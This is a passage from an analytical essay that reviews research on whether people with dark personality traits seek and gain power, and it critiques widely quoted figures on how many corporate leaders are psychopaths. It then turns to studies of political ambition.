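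The results in the last two columns are evidence against the worry. People high in the hostile facets wanted more respect than others but did not feel more respected. Only those high in antagonism reported behaving more assertively, and the difference was slight. Assertive behaviour included assigning tasks to others and voicing opinions. A callous person who wants admiration but seldom takes charge may therefore never become a candidate.

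The confident and hostile facets of the dark triad are also only weakly related. Boldness correlated with meanness at 0.09, and agency with antagonism at −0.02. An employer who picked the boldest applicants would therefore not get noticeably meaner ones. Narcissism is a partial exception, since its admiration and rivalry facets correlated at 0.27.

These findings all come from self-reports in online surveys, and some people high in dark traits may lack the insight or the will to describe themselves accurately. The studies also cannot show whether dark traits make people want status or wanting status fosters dark traits, though the direction hardly matters for the make-up of a pool of people who seek status. Some of the overlap between dark traits and wanting status comes from the wording of the questionnaires, since one of the narcissism scales includes an item about liking to be the centre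 of attention. This problem affects the hostile facets less, which is one reason to give their smaller correlations more weight.

Respect is also a fairly mild thing to want, but the pattern probably extends to control. Mahadevan and Jordan cite earlier research in which people high in dark traits reported stronger desires for power, dominance and leadership. Hedrih (2026) describes a supporting meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) in *Dark Triad traits are associated with self-enhancement and openness-to-change values*. People high in dark traits tended to put more weight on self-enhancement, a group of values that includes power and achievement, and less on self-transcendence, which includes care for other people's welfare. This is roughly what we would expect from people with a personal power motive and little of the socialised kind, and it suggests that a job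 whose main reward is service would attract fewer of them.

### Who comes to be seen as a leader

Bad reasons for wanting power would matter little if the people who had them never got it. Research on success distinguishes leader emergence from leader effectiveness. *Differential Behavioral Pathways Linking Personality to Leadership Emergence and Effectiveness in Groups* describes emergence as becoming influential in a group and taking on the leading role, and effectiveness as how well a person then performs in that role. Confidence and energy help more with emergence, because a group can see them at once.

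Grijalva, Harms and colleagues (2015), in *Narcissism and Leadership*, combined 18 samples totaling 3,131 people and found a correlation of 0.16 between narcissism and emergence (being seen as a leader), after correcting for measurement error. If both follow a bell curve, someone who is above average in narcissism has about a 55 percent chance of being above average in emergence. If the 1 percent of people who looked most like leaders got the job, a little under 3 percent of them would be in the top 1 percent for narcissism.

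Most of these samples were students. In many of the studies, strangers held a discussion without an appointed leader, and raters then said who had seemed like one. This resembles a job interview more than a career. The correlation was 0.18 when raters had known the person for less than a week and 0.09 when they had known the person for longer, but the second figure comes from only five samples, and the difference could be due to chance. Grijalva and colleagues recount an earlier study by Delroy Paulhus in which groups met over several weeks. After one meeting, members described the narcissists among them as confident and entertaining, but by the end they described them as hostile and arrogant.

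Extraversion explains the whole link between narcissism and leadership emergence. Narcissism correlates with extraversion at 0.55, and extraversion correlates with emergence at 0.33. Someone one standard deviation higher in narcissism is therefore, on average, 0.55 standard deviations higher in extraversion, which by itself predicts an advantage in emergence of 0.55 × 0.33, or 0.18 standard deviations. The observed advantage is slightly smaller, at 0.16. When Grijalva and colleagues held extraversion constant, the link fell to −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

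A group that picks its most outgoing member will still pick narcissists more often than chance would, because narcissistic people are more extraverted. The result implies that a panel could stop favouring narcissists by no longer rewarding talkativeness and self-assurance, without testing for narcissism.

Once in charge, narcissistic people were about as effective as other leaders. Across 32 samples, the correlation between narcissism and effectiveness was 0.03. More narcissistic leaders tended to rate their own leadership more highly (a correlation of 0.29), but ratings by supervisors (0.04) and peers (0.02) were almost unrelated to narcissism. This bears directly on the worry about overconfidence.

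An average effect near zero can hide a curved relationship, as it can for the public-spirited candidates in Bernheim and Kartik's model. In six samples totaling 1,713 working adults, Grijalva and colleagues found that supervisors tended to rate moderately narcissistic leaders higher than those with very little or very much narcissism. They suggest that mildly narcissistic people believe in their talent for influencing others, which is useful in a leader, but only strongly narcissistic people show off at every chance. The curve bent the same way in all six samples, but it was weak. It was statistically significant in only two, and the average effect accounted for less than half a percent of the differences between leaders.

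*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) pooled 92 samples and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms stress that the link with becoming a leader was far weaker than press stories about psychopathic bosses suggest. *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life*, an internet survey of 3,388 people that gave special attention to leadership, also found mostly small associations.

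Men with psychopathic tendencies were more likely to become leaders, while women with such tendencies were less likely to be rated effective. Landay and Harms interpret this as a double standard in which workplaces reward men for ruthlessness and punish women for it. They may be right, but the finding for men is about becoming a leader and the finding for women is about performance ratings, so the two do not compare men and women on the same measure. If the result for men holds generally, the slight average advantage understates the risk in fields where nearly all the candidates are men.

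Landay and colleagues also found signs that the best leaders have moderate psychopathic tendencies. They think a little boldness helps leaders make hard decisions in uncertain times, while strong psychopathic tendencies bring recklessness and nastiness. Evidence on the separate facets of psychopathy supports this explanation. In *Can Psychopathy Be Adaptive at Work?*, subordinates who saw their managers as bold reported less abusive leadership, while those who saw them as mean or disinhibited reported more. Managers with moderate total psychopathy scores may therefore be bold and decent more often than slightly callous, in which case the ideal level of callousness would be zero.

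People with the impulsive traits of psychopathy seem to do worse in ordinary jobs. PsyPost's *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* describes a meta-analysis of 166 samples in which people with more psychopathic traits did their tasks worse and engaged in more harmful behaviour at work. Secondary psychopathy, the impulsive and antisocial part, accounted for most of this. Employers who promote on performance will therefore probably pass over many impulsive people, but they have less reason to pass over the callous, patient people whom Althaus and Baumann fear most.

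In the largest study of Machiavellian people, Alexander Marbut, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé combined 163 samples totalling 510,925 people, as Dolan reported in *Massive psychology study reveals disturbing truths about Machiavellian leaders* (2025). Their findings were inconsistent on whether Machiavellian people attain leadership, look like leaders or perform well, so the study does not support the expectation that these patient schemers would do best of the dark triad. Marbut concluded that they were no less likely than anyone else to be placed in leadership roles, and that their bosses and coworkers were no less likely to think them effective.

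The people who worked under them thought much worse of them. Machiavellianism accounted for nearly half of the variation in how good the relationship between leader and follower seemed, and for more than a quarter of the variation in abusive supervision. These figures are very large for personality research, and they may be too high because people who hate their boss tend to rate the boss badly on everything, including character. *Narcissism and Destructive Leadership* found evidence of this bias in research on narcissistic leaders. Narcissism had an average correlation of 0.44 with destructive leadership, and the link was stronger when the same followers rated both the leader's narcissism and conduct.

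Marbut thinks that peers and supervisors tend not to realise how vicious the worst Machiavellians can be, and advises employers to interview subordinates with an absolute guarantee of anonymity. Landay similarly suggested in Medical Xpress (2018) that employers talk to a candidate's peers, subordinates and supervisors before a promotion instead of relying on quarterly results. If they are right, the usual process fails partly because employers ask the wrong people. However, subordinates in the samples that Grijalva and colleagues collected rated narcissistic leaders slightly more favourably than other leaders, with a correlation of 0.12, so asking them would not expose every bad character.

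### Power after fourteen years at work

Nearly all of these studies measured personality and leadership at about the same time, so if powerful people score higher on a dark trait, the trait may have helped them rise or power may have changed them. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative)* by measuring personality first. Students at American universities had filled in personality questionnaires for extra credit before starting their careers. The researchers tracked them down in 2018, about 14 years later on average, and measured how much power they had at work.

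Two studies measured disagreeableness, a broad trait that covers being quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish. In the first, 457 former students reported their influence over decisions, their control over subordinates and their rank. Those who had been more extraverted as students had more power, with a coefficient of 0.25. The coefficient for disagreeableness was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. The second study covered another 214 former students and added ratings from 540 of their coworkers. Its coefficients were 0.24 for extraversion and 0.02 for disagreeableness.

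Anderson and colleagues then looked for circumstances in which disagreeableness might help people gain power. It gave no advantage to either men or women, nor did it help in combative workplaces, in large organisations or among people who changed jobs often. Moderately disagreeable people did no better than very agreeable or very disagreeable ones.

To explain this, the second study examined how people behaved at work. Four kinds of behaviour correlated with having more power: intimidating others (0.21), being generous and caring about colleagues (0.36), being good at the job (0.45), and building alliances with influential people (0.49). Extraverts did more of all four. Disagreeable people intimidated others more (0.22) but were less generous (−0.23). Anderson and colleagues estimated that each standard deviation of disagreeableness raised power by 0.11 standard deviations through intimidation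 and lowered it by 0.16 through lack of generosity, so the two effects roughly cancelled.

So aggression does bring some power, which may be why so many people believe that nice people finish last. They see intimidation work for a boss who has risen, and don't see the equally aggressive people whom nobody would support. But across 73 samples, *Personality and leadership* (2002) reports a correlation with leadership of 0.31 for extraversion and 0.08 for agreeableness, so leaders were, if anything, very slightly nicer than other people.

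A null result from a few hundred people cannot exclude a weak effect, though, and a weak effect could matter at the extremes. In the first study, the data were compatible with any coefficient for disagreeableness from −0.04 to 0.14. If the true correlation were 0.14, the most disagreeable 1 percent of people would be more than twice as common among the most powerful 1 percent as in the general population. If it were −0.04, they would be about three quarters as common.

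The result also has limits. The participants had attended good universities and were on average in their late thirties, when few people run very large organisations. In the second study they supplied the addresses of the coworkers who rated them, so a bully might have left out people likely to rate them badly. The first study excluded people in organisations with fewer than five employees, so it provides little evidence about founders who are just starting out. Disagreeableness is also a broader and milder trait than the malevolence that worries Althaus and Baumann. Anderson noted in Medical Xpress (2020) that the findings do not directly address electoral politics, although he expects politicians to need alliances too.

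The results for narcissism and disagreeableness are more consistent than they first appear. Extraversion is the trait that predicts power in both bodies of research, and it is a large part of narcissism but not of disagreeableness. Members of a group notice confidence in the first hour and learn who is generous over the following years, so quick selection among strangers should favour dark traits more than selection among long-time colleagues.

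### How far the first two premises hold

The first premise, that people with harmful traits want power more than others do, has good support where power means respect. The link is moderate to strong for narcissism and weaker for the hostile facets, which are the worrying ones. The evidence on wanting control over others points the same way. Very little of the evidence concerns people who want to take on a task or serve a cause. If callous people care less about serving others, as research on values suggests, the presence of these more service-minded people may lower the share of callous people among those who seek power. Wanting respect is also different from applying for a powerful post, and the callous people in Mahadevan and Jordan's study showed few signs of moving from one to the other.

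The second premise is that selection fails to remove such people or even favours them. The milder claim, that it fails to remove them, seems to hold for workplaces. In Anderson and colleagues' studies, disagreeable people reached powerful positions at about the same rate as agreeable ones, and Marbut concluded much the same about Machiavellian people. The evidence that selection favours such people is weak. Narcissistic people and men with psychopathic tendencies have a slight advantage, and the narcissists' advantage comes from being outgoing.

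Even if callous employees gain power at the same rate as other employees, some screening may be taking place. Suppose callous people were one and a half times as likely as others to seek promotion, but gained power at the same rate. Then callous people who sought promotion would have succeeded only two thirds as often as others who sought it. Nobody has measured both seeking and gaining power in the same group, so this is only a possibility, but it is what we would expect if Mahadevan and Jordan are right about who wants power and Anderson and colleagues are right about who gets it.

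Slight advantages could still add up over several promotions. If each of five promotions raised the odds that a person has some trait by a fifth, the odds at the top would be about two and a half times those at the bottom. Anderson and colleagues saw no such build-up for disagreeableness over fourteen years, which is long enough for several promotions. They leave open whether disagreeableness helps people keep power, or gain it in organisations where relationships matter little.

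The second of these questions matters most for vast technological power. Callous people gained no advantage at work because they needed support, which their colleagues withheld. Anyone hoping to become the first emulated person would also need backers, engineers and probably a government's permission, so the same check would apply until they were emulated. After that, it would weaken if copies of one person could do the work that rulers and executives now need other people to do.

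## How common psychopathy is among corporate leaders

Popular articles have claimed that 4, 10, 12 or 21 percent of business leaders are psychopaths. The higher figures are hard to reconcile with a meta-analysis by Landay and colleagues, which found that people with psychopathic tendencies were only slightly more likely than others to become leaders. Psychopaths make up roughly 1 percent of the population, and a slight advantage could not make them a fifth of executives. If the 21 percent figure is right, companies must favor psychopaths far more than the meta-analysis suggests.

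### Where the figures come from

The idea spread from an offhand remark in 2002. Robert Hare, the psychologist who developed the PCL-R, was taking questions after a speech to Canadian police officers when he told a journalist, "Not all psychopaths are in prison. Some are in the Boardroom." The international press reported the remark within days. The 4 percent figure comes from *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010), which assessed 203 managers and professionals in American companies.

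The 10 percent figure does not seem to come from any study. William Deresiewicz wrote in a New York Times opinion piece that a tenth of Wall Street employees were clinical psychopaths, a figure that supposedly came from Hare. When John Grohol, who edited the website Psych Central, asked him about it, Hare replied that it had not come from him or his colleagues. He said his own sample was neither random nor necessarily representative, and that its 4 percent could not be generalised to managers and executives at large, to chief executives or to the financial industry. Truthdig, which had repeated the claim, published his reply with an apology in *1 in 10 Wall Streeters Is a Psychopath*.

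The 12 percent figure comes from Simon Croom, a professor of supply chain management. Croom (2021), in *12% of corporate leaders are psychopaths*, wrote that 12 percent of senior leaders display a range of psychopathic traits, which would make psychopathy up to 12 times as common among them as in the general population. Fritzon, Brooks and Croom (2020), in *Corporate Psychopathy*, a book with the same title as Babiak's paper, trace the figure to earlier work by Croom that used a self-report questionnaire. The 1 percent figure for the general population is an older estimate by Hare, and the comparison is valid only if both figures measure the same thing.

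The claim that one in five corporate leaders are psychopaths traces back to a conference in Melbourne. The Australian Psychological Society's *Corporate psychopaths common and can wreak havoc in business, researcher says*, a press release from September 2016, announced that the forensic psychologist Nathan Brooks and his colleagues had found clinically significant psychopathic traits in 21 percent of 261 supply-chain professionals. News reports applied the figure to more senior jobs. CBS News' *Where the psychopaths are* said that as many as one in five corporate executives are psychopaths, under a headline about the CEO's office, and ZME Science wrote that as many as one in five CEOs might be. CBS News also reversed Brooks's advice to employers. He wanted them to check character before skills, but the article said he recommended looking at skills instead of personality.

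### The study behind the 4 percent

Paul Babiak was a consultant to seven companies, the smallest with 150 employees and the largest with more than 40,000. His sample was 203 of the people these companies had picked for their management development programmes. It included 21 chief executives, presidents and division presidents, 51 vice-presidents, 41 directors, 42 managers or supervisors, and three people in other management posts. The other 45 managed nobody, but their employers saw some promise in them or knew that they wanted to move up. More than three quarters of the sample were men. Everyone in it had passed through both self-selection and an employer's selection, so a high rate of psychopathy could come from either.

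Babiak scored all of them on the PCL-R himself. He interviewed them, watched them at work, and talked to their supervisors, colleagues and subordinates, in some cases for up to two years. This gave him much better information than a questionnaire would. He dropped two items about criminal history that did not apply and scaled the score from the remaining 18 up to the usual 40 points.

The average score was 3.6, and 80 percent of people scored between 0 and 3, whereas male offenders average about 22. But eight people, or 3.9 percent, scored 30 or more, the usual research threshold for psychopathy, and the highest score was 34. Because eight is a small number, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 2 to about 8 percent, and it allows only for chance, not for an unusual sample or errors by the rater.

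To compare the managers with the public, Babiak and colleagues had to convert their scores, because no large community sample had taken the full PCL-R. They multiplied each score by 24/40 to match a shorter, 24-point version. The managers' average was then 2.2, slightly below the 2.7 of an American community sample. At the top, the order reversed. A score of 13, which some researchers treat as a sign of possible psychopathy, was the minimum for 5.9 percent of the managers and 1.2 percent of the community sample. At 18, the equivalent of 30 on the full scale, the paper gives 3 percent for the managers and 0.2 percent for the community. (By the paper's own conversion all eight high scorers, or 3.9 percent, should have reached 18. It does not explain the difference.)

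The typical manager in the sample was, if anything, less psychopathic than the typical member of the public, but a few people scored far higher than everyone else. Only one person scored between 25 and 29, and the eight who scored higher accounted for about a third of all the points in the sample. A weak correlation between psychopathy and ambition would not produce this pattern, because it would shift the whole group slightly towards the trait.

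Companies may usually screen out people who are moderately irresponsible and unpleasant but often miss the few who have the full pattern of psychopathic traits and the charm to hide it. Alternatively, Babiak may have formed a strong impression of certain people and let it raise their scores on many items. He discussed some of the scores with Hare, but no second rater scored anyone independently.

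Psychopathy scores were unrelated to rank (a correlation of 0.02) or to whether the company had marked someone as a future leader. Babiak and colleagues give the posts of seven of the nine people who scored 25 or more: two vice-presidents, two directors, two managers or supervisors, and one in another management job. They mention no president or chief executive among them, though people often quote the study about CEOs.

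Whether psychopathy is linked to rank is an open question, because other research does find a link. *Personality differences and buyer-supplier relationships* (Croom, Fritzon and Brooks, 2021) reports higher psychopathy among more senior people in two samples of executives, one made up entirely of procurement executives. According to Scientific American, senior executives at an Australian advertising agency scored higher than junior staff on measures of psychopathic traits.

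Babiak's high scorers tended to impress people but do their jobs badly. Colleagues and bosses had rated most of the sample for company purposes. Higher PCL-R scores went with better ratings for communication (a correlation of 0.33), strategic thinking (0.30) and creativity (0.27), but with much worse ratings for teamwork (−0.71) and management style (−0.49), and worse appraisals from the boss (−0.41). The link with teamwork may be partly an artefact, because Babiak had talked to colleagues before scoring people, so some of the same opinions may have entered both measures.

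Even so, some of the companies regarded certain high scorers as future leaders despite having files full of complaints about them. During the study, two high scorers went on probation and took legal action against their employers. The two people whom companies dismissed for poor performance in that time had not scored high. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that the companies failed to act on damaging information they already had, so a better test would not have helped them much.

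### One in five

The other well-known study, a 2016 book chapter by Fritzon, Bailey and colleagues called *Problem personalities in the workplace*, covered 261 people who worked in purchasing and supply. Fifty-five of them met the threshold for psychopathy, according to Procurious' *Is Procurement Full Of Psychopaths?*. The researchers mainly set out to develop a personality questionnaire for use in business, and the prevalence figure was a by-product.

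Sources seem to disagree about where the people in this study lived. CBS News called them senior US executives, and ZME Science also placed them in the United States, while Procurious described a global survey. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) lists them as members of an Australian organisation. That description deserves the most weight because it comes from researchers who reviewed the study for a meta-analysis, but the organisation could have members abroad.

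The choice of measure affects the reported rate more than the country does. Fritzon's team used the Psychopathic Personality Inventory-Revised (PPI-R), a self-report questionnaire. Its scores are standardised to an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the team counted everyone who scored 65 or more. If scores follow a bell curve, 6.7 percent of any population will score that high, so the method would label about one in fifteen ordinary people a psychopath. Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022) make this objection in *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, and add that the PPI-R has no validated cut-off for identifying psychopathy.

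Brooks himself produced the best evidence against the popular reading. For his doctoral thesis, Brooks (2017), in *Understanding the Manifestation of Psychopathic Personality Characteristics Across Populations*, compared three groups on the same questionnaire with the same cut-off. Fritzon, Brooks and Croom give the results:

| Group | Number of people | Number scoring 65 or more | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
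| General community | 115 | 21 | 18.3% |
| Business | 60 | 7 | 11.7% |
| Offenders | 44 | 4 | 9.1% |

The press release called the 21 percent comparable to prison populations, but the prison figures come from a different test, the PCL-R. When offenders took the same questionnaire as the supply-chain professionals, fewer than one in ten reached the cutoff of 65. If that score identified psychopaths, they would be twice as common among the public as among criminals, though the groups are small enough for these differences to be chance.

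The business group did stand out on one part of the questionnaire, fearless dominance. People who score high on this part see themselves as calm under pressure, socially confident and unafraid of danger. These qualities add to the total score, so a bold and persuasive person scores closer to the cut-off even without being callous.

The 21 percent is misleading because of the questionnaire and the cut-off, but some readers wrongly dismiss it because of a retraction. In June 2017 the journal *Crime Psychology Review* withdrew a related article by Fritzon and Brooks, which reviewed other people's research and had suggested a similar one-in-five figure. A student at another university had complained that some sentences resembled her thesis. Fritzon, who had examined that thesis, told Retraction Watch that she had paraphrased it by accident, thinking the pages were from Brooks's draft. The complaint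 was about copied text in the review, and the data behind the 21 percent were in the separate book chapter.

Brooks also hoped that companies would adopt his team's screening tool, and Babiak and Hare were developing a test for employers called the B-Scan. Their numbers could still be right, but results from researchers with no product to sell would be stronger evidence.

### Pooling the studies

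Sanz-García and colleagues' meta-analysis combined 16 samples of adults outside prisons and clinics, 11,497 people in all. The average prevalence of psychopathy was 4.5 percent, but the samples ranged from 0 to 21 percent, with the supply-chain study the highest. Because the results vary so much, the average is a poor guide to the prevalence in any particular group.

Much of the variation in estimates was associated with the type of measure. Studies that used the PCL-R or its shorter version gave an average of 1.2 percent, with a confidence interval from 0 to 3.7 percent, while studies that used other measures averaged 5.4 percent. Estimates also varied with the people sampled, averaging 1.9 percent in community samples, 8.1 percent among university students and 12.9 percent in organisations.

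The 12.9 percent figure adds little independent support for the worry, because it rests on three samples totalling 668 people, and two of them are Babiak's managers and the 261 supply-chain professionals. The third is the Australian advertising agency, where nearly half of the 204 participants were low-level employees and only about a tenth were senior managers. The figure's confidence interval (3.2 to 24.7 percent) also overlaps with the interval for the general community (0 to 5 percent).

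It is also hard to tell whether differences in prevalence come from the people sampled or the measures used. None of the student samples used the PCL-R, and few people would believe that students are four times as likely as others to be psychopaths. When Sanz-García and colleagues put both factors into one analysis, the type of sample still predicted prevalence, while the type of measure narrowly missed statistical significance. This is some evidence that prevalence really is different in organisations, although sixteen samples are too few to be sure.

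The closest thing to a real figure for finance, the industry in the 10 percent claim, comes from a very small study. Fritzon, Brooks and Croom describe a 2014 study in which Howe, Falkenbach and Massey gave the PPI-R to 55 people in the New York financial industry. Four of them, or 7.3 percent, scored at least two standard deviations above average. If scores follow a bell curve, about one person in a random group of 55 would score that high. Total scores did not differ between higher and lower corporate ranks or between income groups.

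The 2022 study by Sanz-García's group suggests that psychopathy is rarer among the public than the pooled figure implies. It applied six definitions from rival theories to personality questionnaires from 682 Spanish adults. Five of the definitions, modeled on a PCL-R score of 30, required someone to be unusually high or low on about three quarters of the relevant traits, rather than just have a high total. The rate of clinical psychopathy ranged from 0 to 1 percent across the six definitions and averaged 0.55 percent. Psychology students recruited the participants from their relatives and friends, so this sample was not random either.

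### How much selection each figure would require

The percentage of executives who are psychopaths is informative only when compared with the percentage in the population they came from. The formula for a trait that people either have or lack uses these two percentages to calculate how many times as likely psychopaths would have to be as other people to end up as executives. This ratio combines any differences in wanting the job, getting it and keeping it.

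Babiak's sample had eight people with the trait and 195 without it, which gives odds of 0.041. At a base rate of 1.2 percent, the odds in the population are 0.012. Psychopaths would therefore have to be about 3.4 times as likely as others to end up in the sample. For a sample in which 21 percent have the trait, the ratio is about 22. The table gives several other comparisons.

| Group and threshold | Share above it | Compared with | Share above it | Times as likely to arrive |
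|---|---|---|---|---|
| 203 managers, PCL-R of 30 or more | 3.9% | Pooled PCL-R studies | 1.2% | 3.4 |
| Same managers, converted score of 18 | 3.0% | American community sample | 0.2% | 15 |
| Same managers, converted score of 13 | 5.9% | American community sample | 1.2% | 5 |
| 261 supply-chain professionals, PPI-R of 65 or more | 21% | Pooled PCL-R studies | 1.2% | 22 |
| Same professionals, PPI-R of 65 or more | 21% | A bell curve | 6.7% | 3.7 |
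| Same professionals, PPI-R of 65 or more | 21% | Brooks's community sample | 18.3% | 1.2 |
| Brooks's 60 business people, PPI-R of 65 or more | 11.7% | Brooks's community sample | 18.3% | 0.6 |

The ratio of 22 comes from mismatched measures. The 21 percent is from a lenient questionnaire, and the 1.2 percent is from a strict rating. When the same questionnaire is used for both business people and the public, the ratio falls to between 1 and 4, and Brooks's smaller business group comes out below the public. The 12-times figure in Croom's article has the same problem.

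The ratio of 15 uses matching measures, but the community rate of 0.2 percent represents only one person out of 514. If three people had scored that high, the ratio would have been about 5. The comparison at the lower threshold is more reliable because it includes more high scorers, twelve managers and six members of the community, and it also gives a ratio of about 5.

However, 3.4 may well be too low, because the pooled figure of 1.2 percent includes Babiak's own managers, so the calculation partly compares them with themselves. Sanz-García's group found an average of 0.27 percent, or about four people in 1,376, across the three community studies that used the PCL-R or its shorter version. At that base rate, psychopaths would have to be 15 times as likely as others to reach the sample. But one of those three studies had excluded men with antisocial or borderline personality disorder, which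 probably removed some psychopaths and made the base rate too low.

Some of the excess may also come from the larger share of men among the managers, rather than from ambition or charm. In the meta-analysis, psychopathy was more common among men (7.9 percent) than among women (2.9 percent). Men made up 78 percent of Babiak's managers but only 38 percent of the American community sample. If those rates are right, the difference in sex ratio alone would make psychopathy about 1.4 times as common among the managers. The Spanish study found no difference between the sexes, so this adjustment is uncertain.

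The bell-curve model provides another check. If the group were the top 1 percent of a workforce, raising psychopathy from 1.2 to 3.9 percent would require a correlation of about 0.2 between the trait and whatever gets people to the top. Raising it from 0.27 to 3.9 percent would require about 0.45, and from 1.2 to 21 percent about 0.6. Research on careers has found no correlation close to 0.45 or 0.6 for psychopathy. For comparison, the correlation between narcissism and being seen as a leader is only 0.16. It is therefore believable that psychopathy is several times more common among managers, but not twenty times.

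### Chief executives in fraud cases

Six chief executives from fraud cases of historic size scored above the population average on the PCL-R but below the threshold for psychopathy, according to WU Vienna's *Psychopaths in the C-Suite* (2022). If psychopathic leaders are rare but cause most of the damage, they should turn up in the worst corporate scandals. Günter Stahl, Milda Zilinskaite and Stephan Döring applied the test to Jeffrey Skilling of Enron, Bernard Ebbers of WorldCom, Dennis Kozlowski of Tyco, Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers, Calisto Tanzi of Parmalat and Thomas Middelhoff of Arcandor. Courts had convicted all of them except Fuld.

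All six showed Machiavellian tendencies, and two had strong narcissistic traits. Stahl and colleagues found no sign of such behaviour in their childhood or adolescence, and it seemed confined to their working lives, which rules out a diagnosis of personality disorder. The companies had weak internal controls, badly designed incentives and strong pressure on top managers to conform. Stahl and colleagues think that lax companies encouraged these men to act on their worst tendencies, and that the men then made the companies laxer.

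Other researchers have judged similar people very differently. Clive Boddy, who studies corporate psychopaths, compared documented observations of the fraudster Bernie Madoff with two psychopathy assessments and concluded that Madoff fitted them very closely. Fortune (2023) reports that Boddy also mentioned Ebbers, one of the six people Stahl's team placed below the threshold. *Unethical 20th century business leaders* concludes that Robert Maxwell, the newspaper owner who looted his companies' pension funds, was among the chief executives who scored highly on a measure of corporate psychopathy. Others had already nominated the executives in that paper as potential psychopaths, so high scores are not surprising. Anyone who knows how a fraud ended will also find it easy to see superficial charm and lack of remorse in the person responsible.

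A sample of six is too small to show that psychopaths are rare among fraudulent executives. Even if 40 percent of such executives were psychopaths, about one sample in twenty would contain none. A score below 30 is also weak evidence that someone is safe. Fritzon, Brooks and Croom describe research by Hickey and colleagues in which trained raters scored five notorious serial murderers on the PCL-R. Only Ted Bundy, at 34, passed the threshold. John Wayne Gacy scored 27, Jeffrey Dahmer 23 and Gary Ridgway 19.

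### Whether "successful psychopathy" makes sense

The phrase "successful psychopath" is meant to explain how somebody with a serious personality disorder could run a department. An early example, recounted in The Psychologist, comes from Hervey Cleckley, the psychiatrist whose descriptions shaped the modern concept of psychopathy. He wrote about a businessman who used charm and a taste for risk to advance his career, and who occasionally had affairs and went on drinking sprees. But researchers have used the phrase to mean at least three different things.

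Some researchers call psychopaths "successful" if they have merely stayed out of trouble with the law. In a 2001 study that Fritzon, Brooks and Croom describe, Ishikawa and colleagues compared 13 psychopathic people who had never had a criminal conviction with 16 who had. The unconvicted group did better on a test of planning and flexible thinking, and their hearts responded more strongly to stress. Perhaps they noticed danger sooner. This definition of success is coherent, but it sets a low bar and provides no evidence about promotion.

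Others use "successful psychopath" to mean a person with the full disorder who also has a good career. Babiak and colleagues hold that someone who is merely cold or manipulative is not a psychopath, because the term requires a high level of all four groups of features: a deceitful manner, shallow emotions, an irresponsible way of life and antisocial behaviour. These features fit poorly with a job such as vice-president, but a few of the managers they studied had both, apparently because they presented themselves well enough to outweigh poor work. These managers were successful only in the sense that they obtained senior positions.

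In the third usage, psychopathic traits themselves, above all boldness, cause the success. This is the most popular version and the least convincing. Mahadevan and Jordan found boldness and meanness nearly unrelated, so a bold executive is hardly more likely than a timid one to be cruel. Fritzon, Brooks and Croom, who take successful psychopathy seriously, concede that high fearless dominance on its own does not indicate psychopathy. An employer who wants people who stay calm in a crisis can look for that trait directly. But Scientific American mentions a British firm that advertised in 2016 for a "psychopathic" salesperson, and such an advertisement would change who applies.

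The PCL-R threshold of 30 is the wrong cutoff for anyone worried about who gains vast power. It can miss the people Althaus and Baumann fear most, who are cruel and deceitful but also patient. Eight of the checklist's 20 items cover a deceitful manner and shallow emotions, and are worth up to 16 points in total. Two more items, about sexual behaviour and short relationships, could add 4. Someone with the maximum on all ten, but with a steady job, good self-control and no criminal past, would score 20, or about 22 after Babiak's scaling, and so would not count as a psychopath in any of the figures from the PCL-R.

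Babiak's scores put a rough limit on how many patient, callous managers there could have been. About 160 of the 203 managers scored 3 or less, and nine scored 25 or more. Unless the patient and callous managers had fooled Babiak too, they must have been among the thirty or so in between, most of whom probably had milder failings.

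## Who stands for political office and who is elected

Companies choose their executives in private, so a study like Babiak's cannot show whether an unusual manager wanted the job more than others did or was better at getting it. Selection is easier to study in politics, where researchers have measured the character of people who consider running, people who get onto a ballot and people who win. The results differ considerably between these groups and between countries.

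### Thinking about running

Political scientists use the term nascent political ambition for interest in running for office among people who have not yet run. They usually measure it by asking people whether they have ever thought about running and how qualified they feel to do so. The second question partly measures self-confidence, so narcissistic people will tend to score higher on it even if they have no plans to enter politics.

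Julie Blais and Scott Pruysers found in 2017 that people higher in Machiavellianism and narcissism, two of the dark triad traits, felt more qualified for a political career and expected more success in one. Peterson and Palmer (2019), in *The Dark Triad and nascent political ambition*, also asked about the work of campaigning. Machiavellian respondents were more ambitious, liked campaign tasks more and were more likely to think they would win. Narcissistic respondents had thought about running and felt qualified, but were less interested than others in doing that work. A party that expects newcomers to knock on doors for a few years might therefore put off some narcissists, though probably not the Machiavellians. The respondents were students, and few students are close to deciding whether to run. Peterson acknowledged the use of a student sample as a limitation in an article from Susquehanna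 University.

Peterson and Palmer (2021), in *The Dark is Rising*, surveyed 804 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. They compared the dark triad with a "light triad" of faith in humanity, belief in everyone's worth, and a refusal to treat people merely as means. People at the top of the dark scale were about 60 percentage points more likely than those at the bottom to have thought about running for office many times, and about 40 points more likely to feel qualified. People at the top of the light scale were about 10 points more likely than those at the bottom to feel qualified, with no clear difference in whether they had thought about running many times.

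These effects are implausibly large. Correlations among the three dark traits ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 in this sample, whereas most research finds only moderate ones. Machiavellian respondents also reported doing more for charity. Perhaps some people chose high answers to almost everything, because they were rushing or because they tend to agree with survey statements. They would then seem dark, ambitious and charitable at once. This would also help explain why the dark and light traits were almost uncorrelated, although psychologists designed them as near opposites.

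Bell, Kowalski and colleagues (2021) got a different result in *Political Hearts of Darkness*, which used full-length questionnaires with 530 Canadians and Americans from a register of twins and siblings. More Machiavellian people were somewhat less interested in national politics. Once the researchers controlled for five broad personality traits, age, sex and nationality, the dark triad did not help to predict interest in politics.

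Bell and colleagues suggest that Machiavellians focus on what they can control, such as their dealings with a few other people, and see national politics as beyond their control. Interest in politics differs from wanting office, and 84 percent of the sample were women, so the study does not refute the research on ambition. But if this explanation is right, an offer of direct personal control could attract Machiavellian people who would otherwise stay out of party politics.

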